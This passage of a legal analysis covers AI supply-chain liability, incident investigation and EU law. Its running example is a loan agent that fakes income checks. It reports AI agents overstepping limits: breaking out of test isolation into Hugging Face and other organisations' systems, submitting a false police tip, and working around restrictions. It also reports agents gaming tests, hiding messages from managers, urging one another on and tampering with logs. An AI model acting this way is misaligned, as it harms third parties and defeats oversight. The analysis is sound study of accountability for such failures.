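The written agreement is straightforward if the vendor is the provider, because it already has contracts with the developer and the Kenyan firm. If the bank is the provider, Article 25(4), read literally, requires it to sign agreements with suppliers it has never dealt with. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers this unworkable for complex systems. An agent may combine several models and call outside web services while it runs, and the companies behind those services may not know that a high-risk system is using them.

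Schnurr recommends that each company get information from its direct suppliers, who ask their own suppliers in turn. Only a supplier that contracts directly with the provider concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). Recital 88 gives this reading some support, since it refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

The proposal is practical, but it would leave the bank in a weak position as provider. The bank could demand information only from the vendor, and the vendor's rights against the developer would depend on the contract between them. The vendor would then have the same weak bargaining position that makes flow-down clauses fail. Schnurr acknowledges that the article is largely silent on these earlier links and asks for guidance. (Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series, would benefit from the narrower reading.)

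Schnurr would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The exclusion wouldn't apply if the supplier had a contract concerning the high-risk system and had accepted that use, for instance by marketing its product for that purpose. A developer that advertised its model to lenders could not avoid the duty by excluding high-risk uses in its terms.

Schnurr reads the article as requiring suppliers to share only the information that the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act, and suggests that the provider may ask for more when an input has a greater effect on the system's risks. The base model affects nearly everything the loan agent does, so the vendor can ask the model's developer for a lot of information. It has much less reason to question the company that hosts its email.

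Schnurr's paper lists the information that suppliers could share for each of the provider's main duties. At the loan desk, the list would support requests like these:

| Kind of information | What the vendor could ask the developer |
|---|---|
| Risks and testing | Did you test whether the model falsifies records to meet a target, and how often did it do so? |
| Conditions that worsen performance | Does the model behave differently under a deadline or with a long queue? |
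| Updates | What changed in the new version, and which earlier tests did you repeat? |
| Incidents elsewhere | Have other customers reported false records? |
| Logs | What do you record about our requests, and can we have it if we suspect a failure? |

The developer could publish general facts about the model and share test results under a confidentiality agreement. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or trusted third party could examine highly sensitive material, such as details of security weaknesses, though Article 25 doesn't currently provide for this. Source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) may be trade secrets. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets only under paragraphs 2 and 3, but Recital 88 covers them under paragraph 4.

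The agreement should require the developer to tell the vendor about flaws that other customers discover, because the vendor can't ask about a flaw it doesn't know exists. The vendor should also report failures to the developer, which may otherwise never learn that its model faked checks in Bengaluru.

The agreement should set deadlines for suppliers to answer questions after a failure and state what happens if they miss them. The Act requires the provider to investigate serious incidents but doesn't separately require suppliers to help. Schnurr warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after an incident, because each company has begun to prepare its defence.

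### Dividing a €30 million loss

Suppose the loan agent fakes income checks for long enough to cost the bank €30 million: €20 million in bad loans, €4 million in customer compensation, €4 million in repairs and re-checking, and a €2 million fine. The vendor's contract with the bank caps its liability at 150% of annual fees, or €12 million. The developer's cap is €0.6 million and the Kenyan firm's is €0.2 million.

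The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The vendor and both suppliers broke their contracts, and every claim succeeds up to the cap.
- The bank claims from the vendor, and the vendor claims from its suppliers.
- Each cap is a single total for the whole failure.
- Honest income checks would have prevented all €20 million of the bad loans.
- The law lets the bank pass on the fine, and no contract excludes any of the losses.
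- Every company can pay, and insurance, interest and legal costs are left out.

The bank recovers €12 million and bears the other €18 million. The vendor pays that €12 million, recovers €0.8 million from its suppliers and bears €11.2 million. The other rows each change one term in the contract between the bank and the vendor:

| Contract between bank and vendor | Bank | Vendor | Developer | Kenyan firm |
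|---|---|---|---|---|
| €12 million cap | €18 million | €11.2 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| Same cap, bad loans and fines excluded | €22 million | €7.2 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| €24 million cap | €6 million | €23.2 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |
| No cap, because of the vendor's gross negligence | €0 | €29.2 million | €0.6 million | €0.2 million |

If the contract excludes bad loans and fines, the bank can claim only €8 million, which is less than the cap, so doubling the cap would gain it nothing. The bank should therefore negotiate the exclusions before it pays for a higher cap, or at least negotiate the two together.

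The last row assumes that the contract lifts the cap for gross negligence, that the bank can prove gross negligence, and that it can pass the fine on to the vendor. If a court didn't let it pass the fine on, the bank would bear €2 million and the vendor €27.2 million.

The developer and the Kenyan firm pay the same in every row because an agreement between the bank and the vendor can't change the contracts either has with others. Even these small sums are optimistic estimates of what the vendor would recover. If the model performed as its documentation promised, the vendor would probably recover nothing from the developer and would bear €11.8 million in the first row.

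The exception for third-party models is the most dangerous term for the bank. If the vendor owed the bank only what it recovered from the developer, and could show that the model caused the whole failure, the bank would receive €0.6 million and bear €29.4 million.

### Ways to recover more

The bank could sign an agreement directly with each supplier. It would have to be a party itself, because the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement excludes any rights for third parties. Neither the developer nor the Kenyan firm is likely to promise much money, and such an agreement is most useful for information and continuity. The developer could promise to answer the bank's questions after a failure, and the Kenyan firm could promise to hand over its grading records if the vendor became insolvent.

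If the bank bought model access directly from the developer, it would have a contract with the developer but could end up slightly worse off. Suppose the bank pays the developer's €0.6 million and the vendor reduces its own fee by the same amount, to €7.4 million. The vendor's liability cap, at 150% of its fee, then falls to €11.1 million. The bank can now recover €0.6 million from the developer but €0.9 million less from the vendor, so it bears €18.3 million instead of €18 million. The bank could avoid the lower cap by setting it as a sum of money instead of a percentage of fees. As the developer's customer, the bank would also take on the responsibilities for outputs and account activity in the standard terms.

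A parent guarantee obliges a supplier's parent company to pay if the supplier can't. It doesn't raise the liability cap, so a guarantee for the Kenyan firm would be worth at most €0.2 million to the vendor. An independent firm has no parent to give one. A guarantee is much more valuable if the bank has signed with a small European subsidiary of the vendor, because it could then protect the whole €12 million.

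The bank could also pay for a higher cap. If there is a 2% chance each year of a failure this large, raising the vendor's cap from €12 million to €24 million would cost the vendor an average of €240,000 a year, or 3% of its fee. The vendor would charge more than that because it would have to be ready to pay the extra €12 million in a bad year. The higher cap may still be worth buying if the bank would find the loss harder to absorb than the vendor would.

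Raising the developer's cap helps the vendor first. With a developer cap of €6 million, the vendor would bear €5.8 million in the first row instead of €11.2 million, but the bank would still bear €18 million. The bank would benefit only if the vendor then raised its own cap, or if the bank had its own claim against the developer.

Finally, choosing a model by its liability terms would rarely change the result much because the caps are so similar, although OpenAI's exception for gross negligence could matter after a very careless release. With a 2% annual chance of a claim, a cap of €1.2 million instead of €0.6 million would be worth about €12,000 a year. A model that cut the annual chance of a €30 million failure from 2% to 1% would save the companies €300,000 a year on average. The vendor should therefore test how candidate models behave under pressure before it compares their caps. Terms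 on notice of updates, access to logs and disclosure of known failures also deserve more attention than the cap.

### Whether the party that could prevent the failure pays least

The vendor could have prevented this failure more easily than anyone else, by scoring the agent on accuracy as well as speed. The bank could have found the problem by sampling files, but only after the agent had started work. Yet under the €12 million cap, the vendor bears about 37% of the loss and the bank bears 60%. This split is hard to defend as a way to prevent failures, and a higher vendor cap would improve it.

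The developer bears 2%. It didn't choose the speed score, so a small share seems fair if the score alone caused the failure. But how readily the model fakes a record under pressure depends partly on the developer's training. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, some models broke the rules far more often than others. A developer can reduce that tendency once for all its customers, whereas each vendor has to guard against it separately. The developer is therefore best able to prevent this part of the problem, even though it pays almost the least.

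There is still a good case for low caps on developers' liability. A developer charges for usage, and a loan decision that could lose €50,000 may use no more of the model than a draft advertisement. If the developer had to cover that loss, it would have to investigate each customer's business or raise prices for everyone, which would make customers who write advertisements pay for lenders' risks. A vendor that could recover its whole loss from the developer would also have less reason to test its own agent.

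A flaw in one model can also affect every customer at once. If 1,000 customers each pay €0.6 million a year and all suffer the same failure, caps equal to a year's fees limit the developer's total liability to €600 million. If each customer had a €12 million cap like the bank's, the total would be €12 billion, or twenty years of revenue from those customers. Few companies could accept that risk, and one that did might become insolvent before paying most of its customers.

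These arguments justify a low cap for behaviour that the developer could not have expected. They are much weaker if the developer knew from its tests that the model falsified records and withheld the results, because it could have avoided liability by telling its customers. A higher cap for known failures that the developer did not disclose would be a reasonable compromise. The higher cap would also have to cover false statements about testing, and the vendor would need access to the test records to enforce it. A developer might respond by testing less, so the contract should also specify which tests it has to run.

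## Tracing a failure to its cause

The €30 million example assumed that the bank and the vendor could prove every claim. In practice, the proof has to come from records and tests that four companies control, and each has an interest in the result. The companies can lose much of the evidence in the first few days after a failure, sometimes while trying to repair the damage.

### The first days

Suppose the bank's monthly inspection turns up income checks with no payslip behind them. The companies should then take these steps:

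1. Stop the agent and pass waiting applications to loan officers, but keep the agent's servers and memory intact.
2. Halt deletion at all four companies and copy the records to a store that none of them can edit.
3. Fix the setup for testing: the exact model version, the vendor's tuned version of it, the instructions, the permissions and the technical settings.
4. Rerun the failed files on a copy of that setup without changing anything.
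5. Change one factor at a time and rerun the same files.
6. Record what nobody could reproduce, and why.

Repairs to a system should wait until its records have been copied. In July 2026, OpenAI rebuilt an internal system that its test agents had misused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that the rebuild also deleted the messages the agents had been leaving there for one another. The managers in charge did not yet know that the agents were communicating, and within days the agents had set up a replacement message channel.

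Each company involved in the loan desk holds different evidence. The bank has its instructions to the vendor, the original payslips and the loan officers' decisions. The vendor has the scoring rules, the tuning data and a history of changes. The Kenyan firm has its grading guide and, ideally, a record of what graders saw on their screens. The US developer may be the only company that knows whether it changed the model without changing its name. Data protection law may limit who can read some of these records, and in which country.

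Before rerunning any files, the investigators should plot the weekly share of unsupported checks and mark every change to the agent on the plot. This takes a few hours, and a jump from 0.5% to 5% in the week of a tuning round would give them a strong lead.

Investigators need the unchanged rerun in step 4 to interpret the later tests, because a language model can respond differently to the same file. Suppose the agent fakes 5% of checks roughly at random, and investigators pick 100 files in which it did so. If they reran those files unchanged, it would fake the check in only about five. If they instead replaced the US model first and then saw five fakes, they might blame the US model, even though replacing it had made no difference. Investigators should run each file many times under every condition.

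Investigators will not be able to recreate some conditions. The developer may have retired the model version, or the vendor may have overwritten its tuned copy. Investigators should record those conditions as untested, because the companies will otherwise argue that the tests ruled them out as causes.

### What the reruns point to

| Change in the rerun | If the faked checks stop, look at | Company to question first |
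|---|---|---|
| Use another developer's model, tuned in the same way | Training of the original model | US developer |
| Correct the grades and retune | Tuning data | Kenyan firm, or the vendor if its grading guide was wrong |
| Take speed out of the score and retune | Tuning target | Vendor |
| Hand the agent readable payslips directly | Integration with the bank's document store | Whoever built the connection |
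| Order the agent to open a payslip every time | Instructions | Whoever wrote or approved them |
| Stop the agent from recording a check unless it has opened a document | Permissions | Vendor, or the bank if it set them |

The results in the last two rows show that somebody could have prevented the failure cheaply, which can matter a great deal in a negligence claim. They don't show what caused the failure, because a technical block would stop the false entries whatever had led the agent to make them.

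Evidence of poor supervision comes from emails, inspection reports and the dates on which people learned of the problem, since a rerun cannot reveal it. Poor supervision usually explains why a failure lasted rather than why it began.

### When two causes overlap

The tests may also implicate more than one company. Suppose the investigators rerun a set of difficult files with two models and two ways of scoring, and get these invented rates of faked checks:

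| | Tuned for speed | Tuned for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40% | 2% |
| Another model | 5% | 1% |

Changing the score lowers the rate by 38 percentage points, and changing the model lowers it by 35. Those effects add up to 73 points, but the worst and best combinations differ by only 39. The vendor and the developer can therefore each correctly say that the other could have prevented nearly all of that difference.

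The Shapley value, from game theory, is one way to divide the effect. It averages each factor's contribution over every possible order of the changes. By this measure, the score accounts for 21 points (the average of 38 and 4) and the model for 18 (the average of 35 and 1). A court need not accept this division. It would first ask whether each company had broken a duty, and a developer whose model performed as documented may owe nothing for the model's 18 points.

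*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a cause similarly for teams of cooperating agents. An agent's mistake at one step is "decisive" if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, turns a failed run into a successful one. In the paper's notation, *Z* is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Agent *i*'s mistake at step *t* of run *τ* is decisive if *Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0, where *τ*⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the corrected run. This is the "but for" test of causation in law.

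If several mistakes are decisive, Zhang and colleagues select the earliest. This is sensible for debugging but would be unfair as a liability rule, because it favours whoever acts last. If one supplier's agent misreads a salary and the loan vendor's agent skips the comparison that would have caught the error, only the first supplier would be liable. Under their definition, there is also no decisive mistake if two errors would each have ruined the file alone, since correcting either one leaves the other.

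### A harmless update in a hospital

A rerun can also identify a cause without identifying a fault. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's routine update to its risk estimates for elderly patients can make another vendor's early-warning system less reliable. That system is less sensitive for lower-risk patients, so that staff don't get tired of false alarms. Suppose the update correctly moves an 82-year-old from high to medium risk. The early-warning system was tuned to the old estimates, so it now waits longer before alerting a nurse.

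The alarm comes in time if investigators either restore the old risk estimates or keep the update and recalibrate the early-warning system, so this test can't single out the update as the cause. The first vendor improved its product under a plan it had declared in advance, and the second vendor left its early-warning system unchanged. Responsibility then depends on who had promised to test the systems together and whether the first vendor had warned anyone about the update. If the contracts don't cover this, the hospital is the obvious candidate, because it connected the systems.

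### How well people and models find the cause

Zhang and colleagues collected logs from 127 multi-agent systems that had failed at tasks such as researching questions on the web, to test how well language models could trace the failures. Three experts labelled 184 failures with the responsible agent and the decisive step. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per failure. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled the doubtful ones by discussion.

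The researchers then gave the logs to language models in three ways: all at once, step by step, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent at fault and 14.2% for finding the step where it went wrong. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the more realistic logs, which came from the one hand-designed system, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time.

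Those scores come from models that are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. The experts' doubts are less likely to go away, because they arose from cases where several agents had made mistakes and it was debatable which mistake mattered most. Disputes between companies will include many such cases, and nobody will have to reach a consensus.

### A contractor's misconfigured tests

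Anthropic hired Irregular, a company that builds security tests, to supply simulated networks in which the model Claude had to find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude was told it had no internet access, but that it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude then gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

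Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. (It did not say who would pay for any damage.)

In September Anthropic revised that assessment. Its researchers had restarted the models from selected points in the incidents and edited the evidence they were shown, much as in step 5. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so in its case clearer instructions might have prevented much of the harm. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.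 Anthropic concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

The July account mainly implicated the contractor's setup and Anthropic's failure to check it, and the September account also implicated Anthropic's own training. If the companies had settled their claims in August, they would have relied on an incomplete account of the causes. A bank that settles early with its vendor should reserve the right to reopen the agreement if later tests point to other causes.

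The investigation had limits that would also apply in a court case. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed a fourth incident, also in a test by the same contractor. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as severe. Even with full access to the models and their training data, the researchers found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. A loan vendor that can reach the US model only over the internet would have much less information.

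A tester can also give a model internet access on purpose, as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did with Mythos 5 in its own security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A contract for outside testing should state who decides on internet access and who is responsible for what the model does with it.

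### A false tip that nobody noticed

In October, Anthropic disclosed a failure involving Claude Haiku 4.5, which it had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July, the model submitted a made-up tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". No contractor appears in the accounts of the failure.

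The site marked the tip as spam. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and alerted the police on 7 October, though Anthropic dates the alert to 8 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then. They could hardly have traced it, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty.

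The false tip seems to have resulted from instructions, permissions and supervision, all of which Anthropic controlled. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip alongside other cases, such as models working around restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic notified each US government agency involved and briefed the White House. Anthropic considers the practical impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

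If a developer takes ten weeks to notice what its own model did, a bank shouldn't rely on a vendor to notice sooner. The police had no reason to look for faked checks, but the bank can search for them itself.

### Agents that copy one another

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the test without an outside contractor. In July 2026, agents in an internal security evaluation broke out of their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, after Hugging Face had begun to contain the damage (OpenAI, 2026).

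OpenAI's investigation found causes at almost every stage. Training had reinforced increasingly complex cheating. The evaluation included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The isolation failed. An internal team had seen unapproved internet access in late May, but the managers who handled the July problems did not grasp its significance. One company was responsible for all of this, but if separate companies had trained the model, written the test and run the servers, each could have blamed the others.

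The agents also adopted goals from one another. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

If agents from different vendors influence one another in this way, testing each agent alone will not reveal it. Suppose the loan agent passes files to another supplier's fraud-checking agent, which sees the faked income checks go through and starts faking its own. The second supplier could honestly report clean test results. If its agent behaves properly when rerun without the loan agent, that would suggest the loan vendor started the problem, but the second supplier could have tested whether its agent copies bad examples. The bank should require a joint test in which one agent is set up to cheat. After a real failure, it should also have the second supplier retest its agent, which may keep faking checks even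 after the loan agent is stopped.

Outside investigators can help, but they need access and reliable records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who spent six days at OpenAI's premises. METR, which evaluates AI models, says OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Investigators should therefore check anything an agent could have edited against other records.

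### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The AI Act will require some of the records and warnings that these investigations depended on. High-risk systems must record events automatically throughout their life. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and banks must keep them as part of the records that financial services law requires. At the loan desk, most of the logs are on the vendor's servers. Logs kept for only six months would not help a borrower who complains after eighteen, and the Act doesn't list which events a credit system must record, so the contract should set a longer retention period and list those events.

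The reporting duties depend on the type of system and the harm:

| Duty | Who must act | Period or deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs of a high-risk system | Provider and deployer, each for logs it controls | At least six months | December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Report a serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider, to the authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 if someone died; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, December 2027 for credit scoring |
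| Tell the provider and then the authority about a serious incident | Deployer | Immediately | December 2027 for credit scoring |
| Report a serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | Model developer, to the AI Office | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |

The EU did not postpone Article 73 of the Act, which contains the provider's duty to report. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes early warning for authorities as one of the article's purposes. The Commission published draft guidance on the article in September 2025.

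The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines in the table are outer limits that run from awareness of the incident, so the provider can't wait for a full investigation. It may send an incomplete report first. Until it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which is another reason to run tests on a copy. The law firm Latham & Watkins recommends planning in advance how to preserve evidence, and notes that a failure to report can lead to a fine.

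Deadlines that start when a company becomes aware of a failure do not address slow detection. If a 15-day limit had applied to the false police tip, Anthropic would have met it, because it told the police nine or ten days after the discovery and the 72 days before that would not have counted.

The faked income checks may not be reportable under Article 73. They would have to cause serious harm to property or breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, for example by leading to discrimination. If the bank is the provider and its reporting duties under financial law count as equivalent, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of those fundamental-rights obligations. The bank is then more likely to have to report the faked checks under DORA.

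### What the Commission can ask the developers

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, already requires model developers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a deadline of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model acts in ways nobody intended but causes no measurable harm. A US developer that learned its model was faking checks in Bengaluru might therefore have no clear deadline for reporting it.

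It is also disputed whether the duty covers models that a developer uses only internally. Article 55 applies once a developer has placed a model on the market. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion, although agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. It notes that OpenAI did inform the AI Office. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for better rules on sharing such information.

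The Commission is now testing how far its powers reach. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face intrusion and the three incidents in Irregular's tests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), summarising Euronews, reports that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the Office found insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies.

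The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers failures during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. The requests went to the developers, although a contractor had built the environments in which Anthropic's models went wrong. Such an inquiry can establish what the developer should have checked, but it won't settle what the contractor owes the developer.

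### Who skipped the income checks

At the loan desk, identical false entries could lead investigators to different companies.

The Kenyan firm would be at fault if its grading guide required graders to fail any file in which the agent hadn't opened a payslip, the graders could see on their screens whether it had, and they passed the files anyway. The vendor would test this by correcting the grades and retuning the agent. If the faked checks then nearly disappeared, the vendor could claim from the Kenyan firm, but it would still have to answer to the bank, which might ask why nobody at the vendor had spot-checked the grades.

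The evidence would point to the vendor if the graders saw only finished files, in which a faked check looks like a real one, because they could not have graded correctly. It would also point to the vendor if the change history showed that the vendor added speed to the score in March, the weekly plot showed faked checks rising that month, and retuning without the speed score ended them. Together, those three findings would be hard for the vendor to rebut, even if another US model would have faked fewer checks under the same score.

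The bank could have caused the failure with an instruction. Suppose the agent used to refer applications without payslips to loan officers, until the bank complained about the backlog and ordered the vendor in writing to stop the referrals. If restoring them ends the faked checks, the bank's order was a cause. The vendor would still share the blame, because the bank did not ask for false records and the vendor could have warned it that the agent had no honest way to complete those applications.

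Poor supervision could add to the bank's share in any of these cases. Suppose losses are €1 million a month from January to December, and an inspector at the bank finds faked checks at the end of June but nobody stops the agent. The vendor could argue that the bank should bear some or all of the €6 million lost after June, whatever caused the earlier losses.

If the vendor has overwritten the tuned version of the agent, nobody can run the decisive tests. Some laws let courts presume a causal link in favour of injured people, but the bank can't count on that presumption against its own vendor. It would need a contract term, like the fallback described earlier, that makes the vendor pay for unexplained failures up to the cap.

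## Compensating the people harmed

The bank's borrowers can seek compensation before the companies agree on who caused the faked income checks. As outsiders to the contract between the bank and the vendor, they aren't limited by its liability cap, but they also can't enforce the vendor's promises to the bank. English law lets the parties to a contract give rights to an outsider, but commercial contracts routinely rule this out. German courts sometimes let outsiders claim under a contract that was also meant to protect them, though usually not if they have an equivalent claim of their own, as most borrowers do against the bank.

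A victim therefore needs a claim based on a statute, negligence law or their own contract. The choice depends mostly on whether the AI system injured someone or only cost them money.

### Software as a product

In the EU, a person injured by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly extends this rule to software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

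The loan agent injures nobody, so this section uses a second invented case. Suppose the same Indian vendor uses the same US model to build an agent that recommends drug doses for a German hospital. The vendor scores this agent on speed too, and the agent learns to record patients' kidney results as normal without checking them. A patient receives too much of a drug and suffers a lasting injury.

Although the dosing agent is a product, information is not. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

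Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025. If a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't apply the directive itself against a private company. The patient might then have to claim against the state for missing the deadline.

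An agent launched in November 2026 can still come under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one. Its preamble includes modifications that result from an AI system's continuous learning. If the vendor retunes the dosing agent in March 2027 and this substantially changes its risks, the new rules should apply from then on.

### What makes an AI system defective

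A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is close to a description of an alignment failure. The vendor can't avoid liability by warning that outputs may be wrong, since a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

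The directive doesn't settle how much safety people may expect when an AI system makes an honest mistake. If the dosing agent misreads one result in 10,000 and nurses misread one in 1,000, a court could find the agent safe because its average is better, or defective because of the particular mistake. False records are an easier case, because people expect a medical system not to invent test results, however low its average error rate is.

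One of the manufacturer's defences is to prove that the defect probably arose after the product's release. This doesn't work if the defect comes from software, updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A vendor that retunes its agent every month therefore can't use this defence for defects caused by the retuning.

The vendor can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The vendor's own knowledge is irrelevant. This defence would be difficult to use for the dosing agent, given the falsified records in Li and colleagues' simulations. It might work for a behaviour that no researcher had seen and no known test would have revealed. Member states may keep or introduce exceptions to the defence, so its availability can differ between countries.

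### Whom the patient can sue

The patient can choose among several companies:

- the manufacturer, and the maker of a component that made the product defective, wherever they are
- if either is outside the EU, also the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative
- a fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods for others, but only if the EU has neither an importer nor a representative
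- a distributor, if it fails to name one of these companies or its own supplier within a month of being asked

The vendor is the manufacturer of the dosing agent. The hospital is also a manufacturer if it had the agent designed to order or put its own name on it. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) stresses that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if it built no part of the agent.

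The US developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. Its best defence is to prove that the defect came from the speed score in the vendor's design. The Kenyan firm supplies grades, not software, so to hold it liable the patient would have to persuade a court that the grades are an "intangible" item integrated into the agent, which is a possible but weak argument.

The list of stand-ins inside the EU was written with physical goods in mind. A toaster from Shenzhen has an importer, but when a client in Frankfurt logs in directly to a vendor's system in Bengaluru, there is no importer and nothing to pack or ship, so the only possible stand-in is an authorised representative. Medical device law already requires foreign manufacturers to have one, and the AI Act will require one for credit scoring and other Annex III uses from December 2027. For much other software sold directly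 from abroad, the client may be the only party in the EU the patient can sue.

Companies liable for the same injury each owe the victim the full amount. If the patient's losses are €2 million and the vendor is insolvent, the patient can claim the full amount from the US developer, provided the model was defective. The developer's contractual cap of €0.6 million doesn't reduce this claim, because the directive forbids companies from using contracts to limit their liability to victims. It also forbids national ceilings such as the €85 million limit for injuries in Germany's product liability act of 1989.

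Contracts still largely determine who bears the loss after the patient is paid. A developer that pays the patient can seek recourse from the vendor, perhaps under an indemnity like the uncapped one in OpenAI's May 2025 terms. The directive also allows a manufacturer that integrates a small firm's software to agree not to seek recourse from that firm, though the patient can still sue it.

### How the patient can prove the case

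The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the evidence is on servers in other countries. Under the directive, once the patient has made a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that people can understand. Trade secrets don't block disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them.

The court also presumes a defect the patient can't prove when the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, when the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or when the product malfunctions in an obvious way. Under the preamble, a missing log counts as a breach if the law required the product to keep one, so a vendor that saves money by leaving out required logging makes claims against itself easier to win.

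If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. According to the preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut every presumption.

A patient can also benefit from someone else's evidence, because a court may find a product defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective. Hospitals using the same version of the agent run the same software, so the first successful claim could make later ones much easier. Victims have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product's release.

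### When only the output reaches the EU

The dosing agent is clearly a product if hospital staff in Germany log in to it, even though it runs on a server in Bengaluru. It is less clear whether the agent is a product if the vendor's employees run it in Bengaluru and email the hospital a recommended dose.

The vendor has the stronger case under the directive's text. A company can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means supplying it for distribution, consumption or use on the Union market, and putting it into service means using it for the first time "in the Union". In this version, the vendor supplies no software to anyone and uses its software only in India. Only information reaches Germany, and the directive doesn't apply to "services as such".

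Other EU laws expressly cover this situation. The AI Act applies to foreign providers and deployers whose system's output is used in the EU. Under medical device law, a device used abroad to provide a diagnostic service to people in the EU must meet that law's safety rules. The product liability directive has no such provision, and a court may conclude that the legislators left it out on purpose.

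The patient could reply that software is, in the preamble's words, a product "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", and that the hospital uses the agent whenever it acts on a dose. A 2001 Court of Justice ruling in a Danish case offers some support. The court held a hospital potentially liable for a defective fluid it had made and used to flush a donated kidney, although the fluid never left the hospital's control and the patient received only a medical service. But the fluid was used in Denmark, so the case doesn't resolve the question about place.

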